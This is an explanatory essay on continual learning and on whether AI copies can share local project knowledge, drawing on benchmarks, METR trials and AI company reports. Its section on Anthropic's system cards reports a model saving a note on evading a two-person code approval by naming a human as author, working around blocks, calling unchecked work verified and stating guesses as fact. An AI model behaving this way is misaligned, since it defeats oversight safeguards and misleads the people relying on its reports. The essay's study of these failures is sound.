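The two small tables contain 2*dr* numbers in total, compared with *d*² in the original. For *d* = 8,192 and *r* = 16, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4 per cent as many. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the complete addition is about the size of a short phone video, so a company can easily send it to every copy. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Like a KV cache, the addition works only with the model it was trained for.

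A shortage of examples may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the update. *When Memories Get Good* observes that an instance usually gathers only enough useful data at work for very small changes. The value of collecting more depends on how many copies will use the result. Patel is probably right that one laboratory's slides don't justify a custom training process. If a company had ten thousand copies examining slides that its staff prepared in the same way, the training would add very little to the cost of each copy. Hanson's optimism and Patel's scepticism therefore partly reflect different assumptions about how many workers need the same lesson.

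The simplest way to merge lessons is to have all the copies write to a shared set of notes. Merging weights is harder. Suppose two instances start with weights *W* and learn different things, which change their weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂. Averaging them gives:

*W* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2

Each change is now half its original size, and the two cancel where they are opposite. Adding both at full strength avoids the halving, but they can still interfere with each other.

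Another option is to train a central model on the experience of all the copies. Patel credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the idea of agents that go out to work and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind", which learns from them in batches. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes how a company could get there gradually, by fine-tuning its model weekly, and eventually daily, on data that came increasingly from real work.

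Someone would have to check those lessons before the central model learned them, because one laboratory's rule for labelling samples may be wrong in another, and a false lesson can spread to every copy. Customers may also refuse to let an AI company train a shared model on their unpublished methods. The company could avoid that problem in its own research, where it owns both the model and the local knowledge.

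### Continual learning in late 2026

Whether AI products already have continual learning depends on the definition. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* (online by September 2026) counts any deployed system that turns its own experience into a durable improvement in its memory, instructions or weights as continual learning. Agents that keep memory files are an attempt at this. Gradient Flow adds that deployed systems may accumulate logs and documents but are often no better on day 500 than on day one.

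Fewer systems learn by updating their weights during use. S&P Global (2026) reported in February that most deployed generative AI systems did not do this. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that no frontier model could do it at the time of writing. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual alternative, in which a company might collect feedback, fine-tune a new version, test it and then release it. This delays any lesson until the next release, but people use the same model that the company tested. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

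Google researchers have proposed two designs that could bring models closer to learning during use. In Titans, from December 2024, a small memory module updates its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, from November 2025, uses layers that change at different speeds, so that the fast layers can take in new information while the slow ones preserve what the model has already learned.

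Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built with Nested Learning, outperformed standard models on several benchmarks. HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmarks did not test whether HOPE could learn new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that the work was enough.

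New companies are also working on the problem. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram says the bottleneck is understanding new and changing contexts, which is close to Patel's view. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind a training method he and his colleagues developed. Both sources are interviews with founders on a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, so they are better evidence of interest in the problem than of a solution.

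Forecasts vary widely, partly because people are predicting different things. The table includes one by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, which Transformer quotes.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | By January 2026 | A satisfying solution to continual learning | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A single model that learns on the job | A good chance within one to two years |
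| Daniel Kokotajlo | Mid-2025 | Flexible learning during use | 50 per cent by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 50 per cent by 2032 |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | Five to 20 years |

If instances do begin to learn by changing their weights, sharing what they learn may become harder. After a month in different laboratories, they would no longer be identical. A company could still copy the best one in moments, but without a reliable way to merge them, it would lose what the others had learned, as Hanson's plumber did.

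## Experiments that give AI agents project knowledge or withhold it

Researchers can test how much local knowledge matters without waiting for models that learn by changing their weights. They can compare an AI agent's results with and without a project's instructions, or ask the agent to write the instructions itself. These tests can have different outcomes, because an agent that does badly without local knowledge may still fail to use it when someone supplies it, or may be unable to write it down for the next agent.

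### The cost of not knowing a project

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has compared how long outside contractors and maintainers take to work on the same code. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how long a task can be, in human working time, before models fail at it half the time. As a check, they also used a handful of real repairs and improvements to METR's own code. Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long on these as the people who maintained the code.

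The contractors were competent programmers, so much of the gap presumably came from local knowledge. But the comparison covers very few tasks and only the contractors' first encounter with the code, so it doesn't show how quickly they would have caught up. The AI agents' success on these tasks fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If that is generally true, a model that can do "eight-hour" tasks can do work that takes a newcomer eight hours but might take a maintainer only 30 to 90 minutes. Newer models' ability to complete much longer tasks than early-2025 models could doesn't show that they need less local knowledge, because METR chose most of its tasks to require little background.

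In a randomised trial, METR studied 16 developers who already knew their projects well, having worked on these large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

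Becker and colleagues examined about twenty possible causes and found evidence for five. One was that the developers relied on unwritten knowledge of their projects that the models lacked. AI also slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well. This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if they were already so fast on those tasks that AI had little to add. The trial had no group whose models received the missing knowledge, so it can't show how much that knowledge mattered compared with the other causes, such as unreliable AI output.

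METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For new recruits the estimate was 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

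Most of these projects' unwritten knowledge probably stayed unwritten between the two trials. If AI really went from slowing the same developers down to speeding them up, better models and tools must have made up for some of the missing knowledge. They may have inferred more of it from the code, or become so much better at everything else that the gap mattered less.

### Instruction files in software projects

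The simplest way to supply a project's local knowledge is to put it in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public software projects include such a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It typically describes how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether context files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Four agents tried each task with no file, with a file an agent had generated from the code, and with the developers' file. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each agent's code passed all the tests.

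| Agent and model | No file | Agent-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, the agents completed about 60 per cent of the tasks with no file, 58 per cent with an agent-written file and 62 per cent with the developers' file. Neither kind of file changed the success rate by more than chance could explain, although Bakal cites the study as evidence that context files reduce success. The difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant, so the developers evidently knew something useful that the agents did not find for themselves. Both kinds raised the cost of running the agents by roughly a fifth.

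The agents followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and when no file mentioned it, they almost never used it. But the files mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, agent-written files raised the success rate by an average of 2.7 percentage points and did better than the developers' files. The researchers left Claude Code out of this test because of its cost. A laboratory with few written records may therefore gain more from such a file than these projects did.

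Another result in the same study suggests that the agents also lacked details about what each task required. For the 138 tasks, an AI agent had rewritten the developers' often vague descriptions as precise specifications, sometimes including the exact messages the program should print. Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the descriptions in SWE-bench, an older set of programming tasks, in the same way. Without any context file, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57.0 to 70.8 per cent and the Qwen model's from 30.3 to 46.9 per cent. None of the context files had nearly as large an effect. The agent that wrote the specifications had seen the correct solution, though it was told not to reveal it. In everyday work, a newcomer has to know to ask for such details, and someone who knows the project has to supply them.

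The tests also didn't cover everything the context files are meant to do. Code can pass every test and still break a project's conventions, and a maintainer then has to correct it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to instructions that agents can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

Context files may also save time without changing how often agents succeed. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex 124 tasks from 10 projects. Each task had originally required changes to no more than 100 lines. The median time fell from 99 seconds without a file to 70 seconds with one, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 17 per cent. The researchers didn't test whether the code worked. They only checked 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt.

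*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) gives an example of how a context file can save time. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes to run, which a new employee would probably learn in the first week. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about 23 per cent sooner with the file. The result comes from only five tasks, and GPT-5.5 showed no similar saving.

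Across 17 tasks from three projects, Khatri found that the files had no measurable effect on success. Claude passed 53 per cent of its attempts without a file and 56 per cent with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 59 per cent without and 57 per cent with. The study was too small to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Both models were newer than the ones Gloaguen and colleagues used, so there is no sign that newer models benefit more from the files.

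Khatri also examined attempts that had failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. In one, the program needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code waited for the login to fail and then tried again. This may well be poor engineering, but a maintainer might also have known from experience which approach the project needed and not put it in the file. Khatri showed that the existing files did not contain the missing information, which leaves open whether other information would have helped.

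### Learning new rules from the context window

Models may know a lot about a public software project before they read its files, because similar code was in their training data. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having experts write material that was new to the models or very obscure, such as the laws of a fictional country, new programming languages and altered technical manuals. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 of these documents or sets of documents, and the text contains everything needed for each task.

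Without the text, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks. With it, ten leading models from late 2025 solved an average of 17.2 per cent, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. The tasks therefore almost always required the knowledge in the text, but having it was usually not enough. The text averaged only about 10,000 tokens, or 1 per cent of a million-token context window, so the models had plenty of room for it.

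In one example, a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material by drone and told Gemini 3 Pro to use a command that didn't exist. The model correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative left out the request for airspace clearance, which was mandatory under the manual it had just received.

The scoring makes the models look worse than they were, because each task has an average of 16.6 requirements and a model fails if it misses any of them. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76 per cent of the requirements but completed only 22.6 per cent of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by missing just one requirement in each, and three-quarters of those requirements were local rules about things like format, order or special cases. For instance, a model might notice that an event was missing from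 a log but not record it with the exact label the instructions prescribed.

The rules were nearly always in the text, but often nothing in the question indicated that they applied. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for finding relevant passages or checking answers, and none raised the success rate by more than one point. They then had the model list the applicable rules before answering, then check its answer against the list. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate to 28.1 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent. The model did worse with lists made for other tasks than with no list.

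This suggests that a laboratory's records should state which rules apply to which jobs, so that a copy doesn't have to find them among the background material. It also weakens the argument that a model has what it needs once a company's code is in its context window, because a model can read a rule and still not apply it. Similarly, physicists could see the drawing of the short thread in Braginsky's book without realising that they should copy it.

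The models did worst on tasks that required finding patterns in data or working within a simulated environment, solving an average of 11.8 per cent of them. Much research is closer to these tasks than to applying a manual. The scores are now out of date because AI companies have replaced all ten models. But even at the time, newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1 per cent, well below GPT-5.1.

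### Skill files written by people

Human-written instructions made a much larger difference in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of the instruction folders known as skills. The test has 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to natural science. The researchers ran each task three times with skills and three times without, using 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved.

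One SkillsBench task was to identify measuring stations on American rivers that were at risk of flooding. Without skills, the agents improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time. With a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and explained how to calculate it, they succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time. This method is standard knowledge among hydrologists, so SkillsBench tests gaps in the models' general training at least as much as gaps in local knowledge. A better model might already know such methods, and then every copy would know them without reading a skill.

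The size of the gain also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks and skills. Contributors had to submit tasks that were much easier with skills, and the organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also picked unusually good skills, which scored an average of 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. The average gain of 16.6 points measures how much good instructions can help when an agent lacks a specific procedure, not how often agents lack one.

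Newer and stronger models still benefited from skills. In OpenHands, an open-source agent program, skills raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7 by 11 points and that of Claude Opus 4.8 by 8 points. GPT-5.5 had the highest score without skills, 51.5 per cent, and gained 16 points with them. The gain was smaller in software engineering (12 points) than in natural science (29 points), perhaps because models have had more training in software. This may also help explain why context files helped programming agents so little.

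Tasks with short or medium-length skills improved by about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills hardly improved. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the agents did worse with skills, in some cases because the instructions led them to use a complicated method when a simple one would have worked. A laboratory that gave its AI copies every document it had could likewise help them little or make their work worse.

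An agent also has to find the right instructions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports tests on 84 SkillsBench tasks in which the same human-written skills were available to agents in every condition. Agents did best when told to load all of these skills. Performance dropped substantially when they had to choose which to load, and again when the researchers added irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000. Li and colleagues concluded that finding skills was usually not the main difficulty, but each task in their tests came with only its own small set, and a laboratory's library of notes is likely to be larger and less organized.

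### Skill files written by agents

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write useful skills for themselves. One instance read the task and the files, with instructions to write a skill but not solve the task. A fresh instance then tried the task with only that skill. The table compares success rates in per cent.

| Agent and model | No skills | Agent-written skills | Human-written skills |
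|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three did worse with the agent-written skills than with none. The drop was smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark, averaging 1.3 points across seven combinations of agent and model, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills. The two figures are not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the benchmark's organisers have since replaced some tasks and changed the instructions, skills or files for others.

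The researchers checked 12 of the Codex and Gemini CLI runs and found that the second instance never looked at the skill in 10 of them. This explains why the skills didn't help, but not why they lowered scores, since an unread file should leave the score unchanged. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task. These problems are partly faults in the experiment, so the table probably makes the skills look worse than they were.

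Some skills were wrong, however. In a task that required calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the first instance wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and built the conversion into a program. In two later runs, the agent used the program without questioning it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption. The organisers later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres, which makes the mistake more understandable. The case still shows how one copy's guess can become an error that other copies share.

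In the clearest success for an agent-written skill, the first instance had examined a faulty website and listed the exact components to repair, in order. With these notes, the second instance succeeded where instances with the human-written skill had failed. Li and colleagues count this as leakage because the notes amounted to an answer key for that one task. They are right to do so for a benchmark of reusable skills, but such notes would be useful to a laboratory, since local knowledge consists of detailed information about one particular system.

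The instance that wrote the skill was also told not to attempt the task and got no feedback on its advice, disadvantages that a real colleague would not have. The second instance already knew most of what the first could write down, because both were the same model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can't improve by writing itself a handbook before it starts work, but much weaker evidence about whether an instance that has done the work can help the next one.

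### Learning from earlier attempts

Anthropic ran a test closer to that situation. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a sequence-design task in which models received eight graded reports from earlier attempts. The models improved on nearly every metric when they had the reports. This is direct evidence that a record of earlier attempts can improve later ones without any change to the model's weights.

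The reports came from real attempts, and the grades showed how well each attempt had worked. The agent-written skills in SkillsBench mostly lacked both features. An instance could copy what the best attempts had in common and avoid what the worst ones had done. Repeating the test without the grades would show how much of the improvement depended on them.

Automatic tests may grade programming work within seconds, but grading research with a laboratory experiment can take weeks, however many AI copies are waiting for the result. Once the graded reports exist, any number of later copies can read them.

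*EdgeBench* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, measured how agents' scores rise during a long session. Five models worked on 134 real-world tasks for up to 12 hours each. Averaged over the tasks, each model's score after *t* hours closely followed the formula:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*)

Here *S*max is the highest score the model would approach with unlimited time, *t*mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and *β* controls how spread out the improvement is. For Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers estimated *S*max at 0.55, *t*mid at 0.8 hours and *β* at 0.93, which gives a score of about 30 out of 100 after one hour and 51 after 12 hours. GPT-5.5 had a higher estimated *S*max of 0.60 but improved more gradually, from about 31 to 48 over the same period.

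An agent's score can rise with time because the agent learns about the project or because it has longer to work on the task, and the rise alone doesn't show how much is due to each. If it were all due to learning, the agent would get through most of its assimilation time in a single working day, compared with the 80 days that Abdel-Hamid and Madnick assumed for a programmer. To test this, researchers could give a fresh instance the notes from a 12-hour session, or fork the session, and set it a new task in the same environment. If the agent had mainly been learning, the new instance should start well above the usual first-hour score.

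### What nobody recorded

An experimenter can add or remove only knowledge that exists in some recorded form. In CL-bench, the experts made sure the text contained everything the model needed. In SkillsBench, people had already worked out the procedure and written it in a file. Both tests leave out the stage where a laboratory has to discover what its newcomers don't know. METR's trials involved unwritten knowledge, but the researchers had no way to give it to the models.

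People sometimes leave evidence of knowledge they haven't put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) examines how mathematics tutors respond to children's mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step method. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o, by then an old model, examples of how novices and experts had replied to the same mistakes, and asked it to infer the steps the experts followed.

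They then recruited 500 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to write their own replies, and kept 456 after excluding those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check. Some participants received the method experts had described in interviews, some received steps GPT-4o had drawn from the examples, and some received no guidance. The GPT-4o steps brought novices closer to the experts' scores than the experts' method did. This supports Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell, and shows that a model can sometimes extract such knowledge from examples.

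The steps mainly captured how the experts phrased their replies, and online tutoring is an unusually favourable case because the conversation fully records what the tutor did. The guidance was also meant for people, so the experiment doesn't show that a model needed it. The method could still suit parts of research that leave written records. For example, a model could compare code that a maintainer accepted with code the maintainer sent back, and infer rules that aren't in any instruction file.

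Another approach is to have an agent question the staff. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, simulated companies in which knowledge about a table of data had spread unevenly among the employees. An agent interviewed them one after another, noted the gaps in what it had learned and asked who might fill them. In 94.9 per cent of 864 simulations it recovered all the knowledge about the table, sometimes without speaking to the one employee who had known it all from the start. But the employees were also language models, and they could state every fact they had. The agent solved the problem of finding out whom to ask, but real colleagues may also keep secrets, forget to mention something or be unable to explain what they do.

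A trial in a working laboratory or software project could measure what these experiments miss. Agents would do real tasks with all the existing records, and the staff would log each correction they made and whether the records contained the answer. Corrections with no written source would give a rough measure of the unrecorded knowledge. The researchers could then add those corrections to the records given to a random half of the later agents. If those agents still needed the same kinds of correction, writing more down would not be enough.

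## What AI companies report from using copies in their own research

AI companies come closest to such a trial when they study their own staff, who use AI agents daily on code and experiments that outsiders don't see. Surveys, usage logs and case reports from Anthropic and OpenAI show which work staff give to agents, which they do themselves and what goes wrong. But the companies choose what to publish, and they sell the agents they describe.

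### What Anthropic's staff hand over

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. Staff said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

One engineer told the interviewers that "the cold start problem is probably the biggest blocker right now". The engineer meant that Claude does not, by default, have the team's knowledge of its own code. The engineer could have put that knowledge into a prompt but found it easier to do the task without Claude.

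This complaint is partly about time. If a briefing takes an hour to write and the job takes 40 minutes, it is faster for the engineer to do the job. If 20 later jobs need the same briefing, writing it saves about 12 hours, provided Claude needs no more help. An engineer who thinks about one task at a time will never write the briefing, even when the team would gain from it.

Other staff described similar habits. Some gave Claude simple tasks in areas they didn't know well, and people generally made decisions themselves when these depended on organisational context or "taste". This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers most on the tasks they knew best.

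Staff also got local knowledge from Claude. Of those surveyed, 42 per cent had it explain existing code every day. One employee sent 80 to 90 per cent of questions to Claude. Another relied on teammates 80 per cent less than before but still went to them for the remaining 20 per cent, which the employee called crucial. If these two are typical, the code and documents already contained most of what people used to ask their colleagues.

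A senior engineer said that junior staff now asked fewer questions but learned faster. In the model of newcomers and experienced staff, an AI that answers questions reduces *m*, the share of an experienced person's time each newcomer takes. AI copies may therefore shorten the onboarding lag for people too.

In the usage logs, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 actions in February 2025 to 21.2 in August. The average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, although the tasks became harder. The logs don't show whether this happened because Claude found more local knowledge by itself, because staff wrote more of it down, or because they learned which tasks to give Claude.

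Anthropic warns that the survey was not anonymous and that enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Those biases would tend to inflate the praise, so they don't explain the complaint about cold starts. But that complaint came from one person, who was using models that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

### Missing knowledge or poor checking

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a survey of 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it, through which a company would normally supply local knowledge. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would have been lower if it had discussed the question with these respondents.

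Staff reported weaknesses in several areas, including managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, taste, checking results and following instructions. Of these, only understanding the organisation's priorities clearly depends on local knowledge. Taste may partly depend on it, since researchers learn from colleagues which results their group cares about, but a model that doesn't check its results would have the same fault at any company.

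The card gives three examples of failures, and Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 gives five more. The table shows where the model could have found what it needed.

| Model | What went wrong | Where the answer was |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | It wrote a tutorial around a technique that the company's production models don't use | In the company's own systems |
| Mythos Preview | It gave two contradictory accounts of a rule in Anthropic's programming interface, both wrong | In the result of one test call |
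| Mythos Preview | It ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in search of a lucky measurement | Its own notes already called the results luck |
| Mythos 5 | It reported a new release as healthy while errors were piling up | In the error logs, under names it hadn't searched for |
| Mythos 5 | It called a revenue report "verified end-to-end", and the report failed as soon as the user ran it | In a trial run it had skipped |
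| Mythos 5 | It tried to list a human as the author of its code, to avoid needing a second approval | In the approval rule, which it knew |
| Mythos 5 | It built a screenshot tool that could have disrupted the user's video meeting | In a memory file that described a safer tool |
| Mythos 5 | It described a security flaw as real without testing for it | In a test it had set up but never run |

None of the eight cases required a fact that only a colleague could have supplied. One more test would have been enough in three of them, and for the screenshot tool, someone had already recorded the answer. More local knowledge might have helped with the faulty release, because an engineer who had run that service for a year would probably have known the other error names, but the model could also have listed every error in the logs instead of searching for one.

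These examples may make missing knowledge look rarer than it is. Anthropic picked the first three partly because they were easy to share and the other five partly because outsiders could understand them. A mistake that only someone who knows Anthropic's internal systems would understand meets neither criterion, and might also be confidential.

The method of finding the failures has a similar bias. For the June card, Anthropic had Claude read transcripts of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. Claude looked for clear problems that seemed fixable and for mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. If the user never mentioned an unwritten convention, the transcript would contain no sign that the model had broken it.

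In 41 of the 886 uses, or a little under 5 per cent, the model stated unverified guesses as fact, the largest group of problems Anthropic showed. In 16, it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In nine, it worked around a block instead of stopping, and in four it ignored an explicit instruction or a required step. Anthropic showed only some of the groups, so these figures don't give the model's overall error rate.

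Anthropic also lists a pattern it calls "correction fails", in which the model repeated a mistake even though a memory file or the user's repeated feedback already contained the right correction. This matters for copying because a shared correction helps only if the copies act on it. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, and none of its five examples has that label. The closest is the screenshot tool example, in which the memory file named the user's preferred tool and a method that had already worked on that computer, but the model remembered this only after building and using something riskier.

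Saved notes can also pass on local knowledge about how to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic required two people to approve code that an agent had written. In an earlier session, Claude had saved a note saying that it could cut this to one by listing the human user as the author. In a later session, Claude found the note and followed it, until a permission check blocked the change. If the note had been in a shared memory, it would have been available to every copy.

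The June card also describes four sessions that Anthropic chose to represent its employees' typical experience, and these went better. In one, an engineer asked for a translation of safety-test prompts into six languages. The login key for a service had stopped working, and Claude found the cause and walked the engineer through a fix. In another, Claude noticed an inaccurate description in the code. Claude solved both problems without a briefing, while a new employee would probably have lost time to them.

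In the translation session, Claude also overwrote a change that a parallel Claude session had made to the same code. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports a "multiagent turf war" in which agents working on mathematics problems used aggressive tactics against one another over shared resources. Better project records wouldn't have prevented either conflict. Both were the kind of coordination overhead that Abdel-Hamid and Madnick found among human programmers.

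Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem that depended little on other code, equipment or earlier research, so the test came close to separating judgement from local knowledge. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement those four. They attributed the model's failure to find the fifth to poor judgement of its own ideas, too little testing, overconfidence and a shortage of time. Only the shortage of time was outside the model's control, and more local knowledge would not have fixed the other three problems.

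Anthropic still reports problems with the model's judgement in the Mythos 5.2 card of November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model for 16 hours on difficult scientific problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, against 8.4 days for the reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. But the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, exaggerated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

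Collins and Thorne would expect this, because they think specialists learn what is new and important in a field mostly by talking to one another. But weak reasoning, rather than a lack of access to those conversations, could equally explain it.

### Writing down a team's knowledge at OpenAI

A small team at OpenAI learned how much unwritten knowledge it had when it tried to build a product without writing any code by hand. In late August 2025 the team created an empty repository, which stores a project's files and their history, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, wrote everything in it. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the repository held about a million lines of code after five months. Three engineers had directed the work for most of that time, and the team had since grown to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

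The early months went more slowly than the team expected. Lopopolo attributes this to an "underspecified" environment, in which Codex lacked the tools and structure to make progress towards general goals. The repository was new, so Codex had no existing code or history to learn. The engineers had to create the project's local knowledge, as the first recruits at Los Alamos did, and then put it where an agent could find it, which took time that copying an agent doesn't save.

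When Codex failed at something, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex add that tool, rule or document to the repository. Lopopolo gives the example of the team using Slack, the workplace messaging service, to agree on how to organise part of the program. An agent working from the repository has no more information about that decision than someone who joins three months later.

The team first tried to put everything into one large instruction file. The file took up space that Codex needed for the task, and its many rules made the important ones easy to miss. It also went out of date quickly and was hard to check. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs the agent to a folder of design documents, plans, past decisions and known faults. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for passages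 that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

The team enforced some rules with linters, programs that scan code for violations, instead of documents. It had Codex write the linters, with error messages that explain how to fix each problem. This addresses the main failure in CL-bench, where models were given the right rule but didn't apply it. A linter catches the mistake whether or not the agent has read the rule, and it works for every copy. But it can enforce only rules that a program can test, such as limits on file size or on which parts of the code may depend on which others.

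The team's taste in code was harder to pass on to the agents. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and at first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working time, cleaning up the results. They then wrote down general principles and had agents find and repair violations, usually with changes that a person could review in less than a minute. The Friday work shows one drawback of using many copies of a system that has not learned the team's standards, and people had to state those standards before the agents could take over the cleanup.

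In Abdel-Hamid's simulation, adding staff slows everyone down through extra communication. The OpenAI team averaged 3.5 merged changes per engineer per day, and Lopopolo was surprised that output increased as the team grew from three to seven. New engineers may have found it easier to start because the team had written so much down for the agents. Or the agents may have become more useful by the time the newcomers arrived.

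Lopopolo's account is the best description of recording local knowledge at a working company, but it is one team's report on its employer's product, with no comparison team, and the tenfold saving is the team's own estimate. The engineers could also design the project to suit Codex. They favoured well-known technologies that its training covered, and sometimes had it rewrite part of an outside library instead of using one whose behaviour it couldn't inspect. An established laboratory has to keep its old instruments, data formats and code, so it would have more to write down. Lopopolo warns that other projects shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment.

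### Nine copies on one research problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the clearest published case of copies working together on research. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 ran experiments on an open problem in AI safety for five days.

The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, just as people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

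performance gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers, and *s* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher. If *w* were 60 per cent and *c* were 80 per cent, a method that raised *s* to 70 per cent would score 0.5.

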